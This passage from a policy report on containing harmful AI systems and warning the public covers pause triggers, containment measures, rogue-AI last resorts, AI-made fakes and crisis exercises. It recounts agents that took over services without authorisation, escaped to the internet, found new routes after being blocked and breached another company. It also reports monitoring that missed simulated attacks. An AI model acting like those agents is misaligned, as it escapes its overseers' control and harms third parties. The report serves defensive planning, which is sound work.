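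Finally, state and federal officials might disagree. California could order a developer in San Francisco to shut down a model that the commerce secretary wanted to keep running for the army. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but that list does not mention shutdown orders. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Overriding them would prevent conflicts, but nobody could act if Washington refused to. It would be better to let a state order a short pause and to send any dispute to a single federal court, so that judges in California and Washington could not give the same company opposite instructions.

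### A trigger tested on the July breach

The following trigger is invented. An official could order a developer or cloud company to pause an AI system for up to seven days if:

1. the system has taken over an account, computer or service that nobody authorised it to control;
2. it has reached a network outside its operator's control; and
3. nobody independent of the operator has confirmed that every copy has stopped and that the route it used is closed.

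The official would have to apply to a judge within 48 hours, and only the judge could extend the pause. The order could not cover a system that an essential service was using unless the official found that leaving it on was more dangerous than pausing it.

| Date (2026) | What had happened | Would the trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission | No, because internet access alone does not meet the first condition |
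| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using an internal service as a message board | Probably not, since they were misusing the service but had not taken it over |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service | Yes |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | Yes, but nobody knew which developer to order |
| 20 July | OpenAI identified its own agents | Yes |

If OpenAI had reported the takeover, which no law clearly required, the trigger would have given an official six days from 5 July to act before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The length of the pause would have mattered less than the condition for ending it. A three-day pause would have ended on 8 July, a day after OpenAI actually restarted its tests. A seven-day pause would have delayed the agents without fixing anything. But an independent tester who ran the agents again under close supervision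 might have seen them find a new way out, as they did by 8 July. The third condition would also have been useful on 20 July, because OpenAI's first shutdown was incomplete.

The trigger would have covered other incidents in 2026, including those in which agents acted on outside accounts during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, if the agents took control of those accounts. Covering such tests seems acceptable because pausing a test does little harm. The trigger would not have covered Anthropic's false visa applications, because anyone could fill in the form. It also would not cover a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon, which would need a separate trigger.

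The FRONTIER Act's trigger would probably have come too late. To act on 5 July, the commerce secretary would have had to find a material risk that agents which had taken over one piece of software would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. But the bill also requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. Congress could allow a pause of a few days after a loss of control, and require a finding of catastrophic risk only for the 45-day and 90-day orders.

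## How a state can contain a harmful deployed system

An order to pause an AI system works only if somebody can carry it out. A large model has no single off switch because it runs on many computers at once, as Axios explains in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Officials have to find something the system depends on, such as an account, a data centre or a network connection, and reach whoever controls it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that this may not be the developer. Before giving an order, they write, an official needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

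### Points of containment

The table lists measures roughly from least to most disruptive. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the person contacted can be reached and agrees to act.

| Measure | Who holds the switch | Speed | What the state must know first | What else stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict an account or feature | Developer | Minutes | Which account or feature | That customer's work |
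| Withdraw the model | Developer, and cloud companies that resell it | Hours | Which model | Every service built on it |
| Cut off computing | Cloud company or data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Which machines | Other programs on those machines |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued the passwords and keys | Minutes for known ones, days to find the rest | Which ones the agent holds | Legitimate software that uses the same ones |
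| Block traffic | Network operators | Hours to days | Which addresses the agent uses | Unrelated sites at those addresses |
| Disconnect the affected service | The hospital, bank or other victim | Minutes | Only that an attack is under way | The service itself |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or grid operator | Uncertain | Which building | Everything else in the building |

A developer can restrict an account quickly only if it has noticed a problem. In a test described in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and reported by Axios, the company's automated monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the delay while people decide but would still depend on an alert to start them.

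A developer can withdraw a whole model within hours, as Anthropic did after a US government order on Friday 12 June 2026. The government ordered it only to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, including Americans, and by late that night had asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. It acted this quickly even though it thought the order rested on a misunderstanding. The withdrawal affected far more people than the order named, probably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality.

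Cloud companies can stop a system without the developer's agreement. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that a data-centre operator may be unwilling to act or impossible to reach. A court order could overcome a refusal but would take time.

Revoking credentials closes only the routes that responders know about. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July 2026, but three days later the agents got back on the internet by another route. Companies can prepare by keeping better track of what each agent is allowed to use. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

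When network operators block a service, they can do a lot of damage to bystanders. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of IP addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Unrelated shops and online services went down, while many people could still use Telegram. Blocking an AI agent that runs on rented cloud servers would present the same difficulty.

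The victim of a harmful AI system can act against it with less information than anyone else needs. Hugging Face, for example, shut out OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. But a victim that disconnects protects only itself, and a hospital that goes offline may have to cancel surgeries.

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the electricity at best a weak backstop. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. US officials also have no lawful way to cut power quickly, so if companies refuse to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting power makes most sense against a moderately dangerous system that runs on known machines and cannot quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

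### Hosted, stolen and open-weight models

Which of these measures will work depends mainly on who has a copy of the model.

| | Hosted only by its developer | Stolen | Open-weight and already copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The developer and its cloud partners | Also the thief, and anyone the thief gives it to | Anyone with suitable computers |
| Can the developer stop every copy? | Yes, if it knows where they all are | No | No |
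| What remains if recall fails | Cloud companies, credentials and network blocks | Finding the thief's computers; protecting likely targets | Stopping the harmful user; slowing new downloads; protecting likely targets |

Recall works for a hosted model because every request goes to a computer that the developer or its partner controls. Once they block those requests, an agent that relies on the model can no longer plan its next step. But any ordinary malicious software the agent has installed keeps running, and any passwords the agent has stolen still work. Responders therefore have to clean up the victims' systems as well as withdraw the model.

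A developer can also lose some control over a closed model by licensing it privately. In a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses its model to a firm that adapts it into an agent for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but the developer cannot switch anything off, so an official who called only the developer would lose time.

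If someone steals a model, withdrawing the official version cuts off legitimate customers but leaves the stolen copy running, so the state has to find that copy. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so there are many more places to look, and some may be in countries that will not help. The most capable models still need expensive chips, so cloud companies may be able to spot an unusual customer. The developer can help by telling responders what the model can do and how to recognise its output.

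Chips could one day provide another way to shut down a stolen model. In 2024 CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, which an authority could refuse to renew. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to build it into all advanced chips, and chips already sold without it would keep working. For now the best protection is to prevent the theft, and Somani and colleagues recommend that governments help secure model weights.

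Most copies of an open-weight model belong to people who are doing nothing wrong. A government could ask download sites to remove the model, which would slow new users but not affect existing copies. It could also tell cloud companies to stop running the model, but defenders would lose access too. Hugging Face's responders relied on an open-weight model in July after commercial ones refused to help them. Closing the accounts and blocking the servers of the person or agent doing harm is usually better than targeting the model. Someone who runs the model on their own computers has no account to close, so the state must rely on police work and on fixing the weaknesses that the attacker exploits.

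### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an agent is spreading, and the number of machines it controls doubles every T hours. If officials take D hours to decide, the problem grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before anyone acts. With a doubling time of six hours:

| Time to decide | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.08 | 1.06 times |
| 6 hours | 1 | 2 times |
| 24 hours | 4 | 16 times |
| 48 hours | 8 | 256 times |
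| 7 days | 28 | 268 million times |

If the number of machines doubled every six hours, ten would become 2,560 in 48 hours. Halving the decision time to 24 hours would leave 160. These times are realistic for institutions. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which the state's expert group has proposed cutting to 48 hours. A federal proposal described in *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would allow seven days. The California and federal limits cover only reporting, and officials would need further time to decide.

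The growth in the last row of the table is impossible, because ten machines would become 2.7 billion, far more than could run a large model. Doubling slows as an agent runs out of suitable machines. If it could reach only 1,000 machines, a standard model of limited growth gives about 720 after 48 hours instead of 2,560. The spread of the Slammer worm in January 2003 also slowed. The worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, but slowed within minutes as it clogged the networks it was using. It had infected most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

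Responders can also slow the agent's spread before they can stop it. Over 48 hours, the spread alone would multiply the number of affected machines by 256. If responders cleared half of the affected machines every eight hours, they would cut that number by a factor of 64, leaving only fourfold growth. This is a strong reason to let junior officials take small steps, such as suspending suspect accounts, while ministers consider a larger one.

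The formula applies only to harm that spreads by copying, not to harm such as July's breach or an outage at a major AI provider. An official who assumed doubling in every case would order too many shutdowns. The number of machines is also a poor measure of harm, since one machine in a water company may matter more than a thousand home computers.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher's framework for matching the response to the type of incident covers only catastrophic losses of control. He divides those in which humans could still regain control into adversarial and accidental incidents. In an adversarial incident, the system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental one, several systems may interact too fast for people to supervise, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash.

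He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These act automatically, separate the systems from one another and reset easily once someone has found the fault. Adversarial incidents call for a series of deliberate steps, each with authorisation from a more senior official, and responders keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat has gone. Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

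| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches; limits on how fast a system acts |
| 1: significant restrictions | Shutting down networks or computing, with help from other countries | Emergency orders from regulators; dividing up national networks |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Cutting power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

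A Class 2 response could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would generally not let an automatic rule trigger it, because responding to a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks officials should use a class of response only when the expected damage from the incident is about as large as the damage from the response.

The framework's most useful rule is to neutralise the threat before lifting containment. OpenAI broke this rule in July 2026, when it restarted its tests before its leaders understood how the agents were working together. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until someone has checked them, which would have suited those tests.

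The distinction between adversarial and accidental incidents will be harder to apply. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers and had no evident plan to escape human control, but they adapted whenever someone blocked them. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how responders would tell the two types apart. Responders could postpone the question by pausing the system quickly, as they would for an accident, and lifting the pause only after a check, as they would for an adversary.

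He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. That is right for a test environment, but in a hospital, disconnecting the system may be more dangerous than leaving it connected, so the safe default there might be a simpler system that staff have practised using.

### Last-resort options

All these measures might fail against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

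| Option | Intended effect | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools that fight the rogue AI | Compete with it for computing power, or find and delete it | A tool strong enough to win might also escape control | Relatively promising, but highly speculative |
| Global internet shutdown | Stop it spreading and coordinating | The internet has few central points, and society depends on it | Hard to achieve, probably incomplete, and would not remove the AI |
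| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics and power supplies it needs | Uncertain effect, enormous damage and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |

Vermeer divides the AI tools into "digital vermin", which would spread and use up computing power, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would delete the rogue AI. The hunter/killer programs might have an advantage, because a government could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computers. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing a system that responders have already contained.

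The easiest way to shut down the internet might be to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it, and responders would then have to search for the AI without internet access.

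Using nuclear explosions to disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse is a worse option. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Power grids might fail while the walls of data centres protected the computers inside. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution, which makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. This is a preliminary analysis by one researcher, and he left out smaller, local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He thinks these would probably be better wherever officials can identify specific targets.

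A national internet shutdown is easier to achieve than a global one. In January 2011 the Egyptian government disconnected most of the country within hours by ordering a handful of providers to suspend service. The shutdown lasted about five days, and the OECD put the direct cost at around $90 million. A shutdown would be slower and far more expensive in a country with more providers and with hospitals and banks that depend on online services.

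### Acting without the developer

If the developer is unknown or refuses to help, a state can disconnect its own agencies, revoke the credentials it has issued, and advise hospitals and utilities on what to switch off. Where the law allows, it can also order data centres and network operators on its territory to act.

Police have also cleaned infected machines remotely. In August 2023 the FBI and foreign partners took over servers that controlled Qakbot, malicious software on more than 700,000 computers, and used them to send out a program that removed it. The operation needed court orders and long preparation. It also depended on Qakbot being controlled from central servers, and an AI agent might not be.

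In September 2026 the British government rejected a proposal for a legal power to switch off dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or develop it (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, citing the BBC). That is a good argument about an attacker abroad, who would be unaffected by a British ban. It is much weaker if the dangerous agent is running in a British data centre, or if a faulty model is making decisions in British hospitals, because a domestic switch would then remove the danger to the people the government is responsible for.

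Governments also need to know who is behind an attack before they accuse anyone or retaliate. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found that attribution was essential to shaping the international response. Attribution matters less for the first defensive steps, since a water company can disconnect its pumps from the internet without knowing who is attacking them.

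### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the June withdrawal was necessary. Anthropic argued that the flaw behind the order was minor and also present in competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

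Customers lost access to the two models overnight. Sessions in progress ended in errors, and new requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That fallback probably spared many customers a complete outage, and it was available because the order covered only those two models. If the government had shut down all of Anthropic's models, or a cloud company that served them, customers would have needed another provider, which might not have had enough capacity for everyone at once.

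The more people depend on a model, the more likely an attack must be to justify withdrawing it. Suppose withdrawing a model for a day would cost its users £200 million, and the attack this might prevent would cost £10 billion. The withdrawal is worth it if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent. If banks and hospitals come to rely on the model, and a day without it costs £2 billion, officials would need to put that chance above 20 per cent. Gathering the extra evidence takes time, and a spreading agent could double in number several times while they wait.

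Money also doesn't cover all of the harm, since a patient who misses urgent treatment may not recover. Officials should therefore restore essential services first if they can do so safely. The law firm Greenberg Traurig responded to the June order by telling companies to review how deeply they had built such models into their products and what they would need to keep operating. McEachran (2026) likewise argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations need a plan for a shutdown.

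Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know society can bear it. A government could improve its ability to contain AI by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to show that they can run for several days without their main AI provider.

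## Warning the public when information cannot be trusted

Containing a harmful AI system can take hours or days, and in the meantime people may need to stop drinking tap water or stay away from a hospital. They will do so only if an official warning reaches them and they believe it. AI has made warnings harder to believe, because anyone can now produce a realistic photograph of a disaster or a fake government notice in minutes.

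### How a warning travels

In the United States, more than 2,000 federal, state, local and tribal bodies can send alerts through IPAWS, a system run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). An official decides that there is a danger, writes a message and signs it digitally. The signature is a code that the sender's software calculates from the message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who sent the message and that nobody has altered it.

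The alert then takes several routes, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the FCC, the US communications regulator. Phone companies use cell broadcast, which sends the message from phone masts to every compatible phone in the area without needing anyone's number. Radio and television stations interrupt their programmes to broadcast the alert, which they can receive from IPAWS over the internet or by listening to another station, whose coded tones they then repeat.

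The UK has sent alerts by cell broadcast since 2023 and lists current ones on a government website, where people can check them. Ministers can require broadcasters to carry an announcement, but British stations have no automatic system for interrupting programmes.

Many people do not act as soon as they get a warning. The National Academies' research review *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes delays while families gather or parents collect children from school. People also check the news and ask their neighbours, which researchers call "milling".

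| Step | What should happen | What AI could corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Officials judge that there is a danger | Fake photographs and reports could mislead them |
| Authentication | The system checks that the sender is authorised | An AI agent could steal a login or signing key |
| Cell broadcast | Masts send the alert to nearby phones | An attacker could use AI to help set up a fake mast |
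| Radio and television | Stations broadcast the alert | AI agents could find and hijack poorly protected equipment |
| Repetition | News sites and platforms pass it on | Fake alerts and false cancellations could spread beside it |
| Confirmation | People ask neighbours, search engines and chatbots | Chatbots could repeat falsehoods, and fake accounts could pose as neighbours |
| Action | People shelter, leave or avoid something | False directions could send them towards the danger |

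A 2016 study found ways to fake or block phone alerts, but the FCC knows of no successful attack. In 2025 and 2026, however, attackers took over radio stations' equipment and played alert tones and a song with racial slurs. They did not need AI, because the equipment was badly secured. Since 29 September 2026 broadcasters have had to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and put equipment behind firewalls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission's final rule on Emergency Alert System cybersecurity requirements* (2026). An AI agent could search much faster than a person for stations that have not complied.

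### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency ran a missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", but also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". One worker mistook the drill for a real attack and sent a live alert. At 8:07 am, phones and television stations across the state carried a warning to seek immediate shelter from a ballistic missile.

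The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false. The state's investigation report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that staff were already telling callers so at 8:07. At 8:13 they cancelled the alert, which kept it from reaching phones that had been switched off but did not notify people who had already seen it. The agency posted a correction on Twitter at about 8:20. MPR News (2018) reported that Governor David Ige had known since 8:09 that the alert was false but did not share the correction until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password. Phones, radio and television did not carry the correction until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

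Staff spent much of the delay working out how to send a correction. They had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it had no step for a false alarm, even though the agency's planners had already seen the need for one. Staff also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA, which they reached at 8:30. They then had to write the correction because none had been prepared.

In the Senate testimony *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one worker thought the attack was real. She also recommended sending corrections over the same systems as the original alert.

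The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that most surveyed residents looked for more information instead of sheltering immediately. This differs from McGinnis's description of "widespread panic". Some residents would have struggled to reach officials because many emergency calls did not connect (NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*).

Two studies of Twitter posts also found that people sought confirmation and that some distress persisted. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) examined 14,530 posts. Before the correction, people asked whether the threat was real. Afterwards, some asked how they could trust the next alert. A larger study, summarised in UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, covered 1.2 million posts by 14,830 people. Expressions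 of anxiety rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes until the all-clear, and some people remained more anxious for at least two days. Some also doubted the corrections on Twitter. People who post on Twitter are not typical of the population, but the survey likewise found that people wanted confirmation from several channels.

The damage to trust may be limited. Sarah DeYoung, who led the survey, says false alarms generally do not make people ignore later warnings, although her respondents were more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning.

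### AI-made falsehoods in real emergencies

A fake image misled officials in Daejeon, South Korea, after a wolf escaped from the city's zoo on 8 April 2026. The image appeared to show the wolf on a city street. Fire officials consulted zoo staff and passed it to the city government, which sent residents a safety alert, according to Newswav's *Search for escaped wolf in South Korea enters fourth day*. The search team relocated, and officials showed the picture at a press briefing (PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026)).

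Police say a 40-year-old man used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a street photograph and posted it in a company group chat, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*. By the fourth day of the search, news reports were calling the image a fake. Officials formally confirmed this between 13 and 15 April, according to the blog post *One AI-Generated Wolf Photo Threw South Korea Into Chaos* (2026). Searchers caught the wolf after nine days, but it is unclear how much sooner they would have found it without the image.

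British railway managers corrected a similar mistake much faster. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture appeared to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half to inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services (1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025)). Nobody has publicly identified the picture's creator, and the use of AI is suspected but not proven (CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025)).

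A chatbot can also mislead people without anyone intending it. During a Pacific tsunami alert in July 2025, xAI's Grok repeatedly told users that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled when it was still in effect, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). The article does not establish how long the errors lasted or whether they kept anyone in danger. A false cancellation may be worse than a false alarm because it could send people back to the beach.

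Other fakes aim to change what people think about an attack. After the Bondi Beach shooting in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared an AI-made image that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries. The image got more than ten million views, according to *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026). Stockwell does not say who made it or how long a correction took.

Stockwell's centre at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted 15 crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI played a significant part in spreading false information (Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). But it found no measurable effect of AI-made content on the result of the 2024 US election (National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*), although many people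 had feared a large one.

One likely reason is that rumours were already plentiful. In November 2026, posts told Americans to prepare for a secret national emergency by storing 90 days of supplies (Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026)). Officials had to respond, though there is no evidence that AI wrote the posts. The election finding is only partly reassuring about emergencies, because voters have months to hear a correction and someone deciding whether to leave the coast may have 20 minutes.

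### How far to believe an alarming message

Suppose a resident sees 40 alarming posts about local dangers in a year, and two of them are true. Without other information, any one post has a 5 per cent chance of being true.

She then calls the water company about a post claiming that the supply is contaminated. If the company would confirm a true warning 90 per cent of the time and mistakenly confirm a fake one 2 per cent of the time, a confirmation is 45 times as likely when the warning is true. When the company confirms the warning, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that it is true by 45, from 2:38 to 90:38, which is a 70 per cent chance.

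| Type of message | True to fake | Chance it is true | After one independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 2 to 38 | 5% | 70% |
| Social media post, with ten times as many fakes | 2 to 380 | 0.5% | 19% |
| Official phone alert | 100 to 1 | 99% | 99.98% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. When there are ten times as many fakes, a true post is much harder to believe, and one confirmation is no longer enough. People can rely on official alerts only while false ones remain rare.

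The confirmation must also be independent. A neighbour who has only seen the same post cannot confirm it. If a warning has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and a chatbot that relies on such posts would confirm 90 per cent of true warnings and 60 per cent of fakes, the chatbot's confirmation raises that chance to only about 7 per cent.

Even a 5 per cent chance that the tap water is poisoned is a good reason to avoid it for an hour while checking, but perhaps not to drive a family out of town at night.

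### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Digital signatures work well where alert systems use them. US broadcasters must reject an internet alert with an invalid signature, but may still broadcast one with no signature. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; The Emergency Alert System* (2026) proposes making them reject unsigned alerts too. In a national test in 2023, only 23 of 20,682 participants reported a problem with the signature, so the change would probably block few genuine alerts. The older tones that stations relay to one another are harder to sign. A signature could add 8.6 seconds at each station, or 43 seconds over a chain of five.

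A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. Authorised officials sent the false alerts in Hawaii and Daejeon. Requiring a second officer's approval would have helped in Hawaii, but probably not in Daejeon, where several officials believed the photograph. Signatures also do not help someone looking at a screenshot of a fake alert. In 2026 an AI-made notice with state seals and a forged signature announced restrictions on outdoor events in Mississippi, and officials had to disown it (Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026)). A public list of genuine alerts, like Britain's, lets people check whether an alert is real.

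Offline channels are a valuable backup. Hawaii still has outdoor sirens, which signal people to tune in for instructions (Honolulu Department of Emergency Management (2026)). But people can't tell from a siren what the danger is. When fire approached Lahaina in August 2023, Maui's emergency chief did not sound the sirens, and later said that people might have expected a tsunami and fled uphill towards the flames. Radio can carry instructions, and the older relay between stations works without the internet. This makes the relay the most resilient channel, but it is also one of the easiest to fake because it is the part of the American system that doesn't use digital signatures.

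The evidence for trusted local messengers is more indirect. In the Hawaii survey, 16 per cent of respondents said they had seen and shared a post by Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, that called the alert a mistake. Only about 30 per cent of people in the UK say they trust the government, according to UK Government Communications' *RESIST 3*. A local doctor may therefore persuade people a minister cannot. But messengers need direct contact with someone who has first-hand knowledge, or they may repeat rumours.

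There is less evidence on agreements with platforms. The EU's crisis mechanism can require the largest platforms to promote official information (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, 2025). This requires a formal decision, so it will rarely help in the first hour. In February 2026 Stockwell's centre urged the British government to write a crisis plan for AI-made falsehoods (Horton, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, 2026). The plan should include a contact at each chatbot company who can act at any hour if the company's chatbot contradicts an official warning.

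There is better evidence for correcting false information early. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, an AI-driven news site published false information about the attacker. Police said the next day that a name circulating online was wrong, but a judge allowed the media to publish the attacker's real name only on the third day, after rioting had begun. When a car hit a crowd in Liverpool in May 2025, police described the suspect within about two hours as a white British man. No comparable riots followed, although Stockwell reports that inauthentic accounts produced 40 per cent of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker. The comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody died in Liverpool.

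Corrections can also improve chatbots' answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok and one of Google's Gemini models gave correct answers about some false claims after the charity published its fact checks. Officials should therefore post corrections as plain text on a public web page as well as sending them to phones.

Fact-checkers can also warn people about common fakes in advance, a practice they call "prebunking". Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) did this in September for a wave of AI-made videos about severe storms. Longer conversations can change minds too. Stockwell describes a trial with 2,000 people in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, but few people will have time for such a conversation during an evacuation.

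### Announcing an incident whose cause is unknown

In the invented attack on water companies, officials know the water is dangerous hours before anyone knows an AI agent is responsible. The first alert does not need to mention AI. It could read: "Milltown water: do NOT drink, cook or wash with tap water. Too much of a treatment chemical got in. Boiling does not help. If your mouth or skin burns, rinse with bottled water and call 911. Cause not yet known. Next update at midnight on local radio and from the county health department." This fits the 360-character limit for American phone alerts.

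When officials don't know the cause of an emergency, saying so is safer than guessing. On the day of the Hawaii alert, the governor said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button" (Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018)). Investigators later found that the worker had meant to send the alert. The governor's mistake did little harm, but a wrong guess about an AI attack could provoke a conflict between states or lead hospitals to switch off safe systems.

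Saying nothing can also do harm. A parliamentary inquiry into the Southport riots found that the lack of facts "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". If officials have good reason to suspect an AI system, they should say that they are investigating it, what they have ruled out and when they will next report. They may depend on the developer for much of this information, so they should also say which facts come from the company and which they have checked.

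An AI agent that is still running, or its operator, could read the warning and issue a false all-clear. To guard against this, the first alert could tell people to trust a cancellation only if it arrives by the same route. That rule is fair only if officials can quickly send a cancellation that way. During Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert, it would have left people in fear for 38 minutes while the truth was already on Twitter. Agencies therefore need to have a correction written and approved before they send an alert.

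Officials can reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy by applying the hospital playbook's rule to warnings and requiring more evidence when a mistaken warning would do more harm. One credible report is enough to ask people to avoid tap water for an hour. An evacuation can itself injure people, so officials should normally have a second, independent source before calling for one, unless waiting would be more dangerous. They can wait for stronger evidence before saying publicly who or what caused the incident.

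Network Rail came close to this approach in Lancaster. It stopped the trains because of one photograph, sent people to look at the bridge and reopened the line that night. In Daejeon, police later used security cameras to find the man who had made the wolf image. If officials had checked footage from the junction on the first day, they might have seen that the wolf had never been there.

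## Exercises, trained staff and surge capacity

Hawaii's many missile drills did not prepare its emergency staff to correct a false alarm, because their checklist had no step for one.

An exercise can show whether people know their roles, whether information reaches the person who needs it, and whether that person has the authority to act. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a simulated crisis. In a functional exercise, they also make the calls and draft the orders, and may discover problems such as an out-of-date phone number. Neither kind can show how likely the crisis is, because the organisers choose the scenario. Officials who spend a day imagining an escaped AI agent may come to think it more likely because they can now picture it. An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings, as Britain learned from Exercise Cygnus, its 2016 pandemic flu exercise.

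### RAND's simulated National Security Council

The best-documented AI crisis exercises are RAND's "Day After" games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. RAND's Rich Girven says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

A session takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with these participants:

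| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

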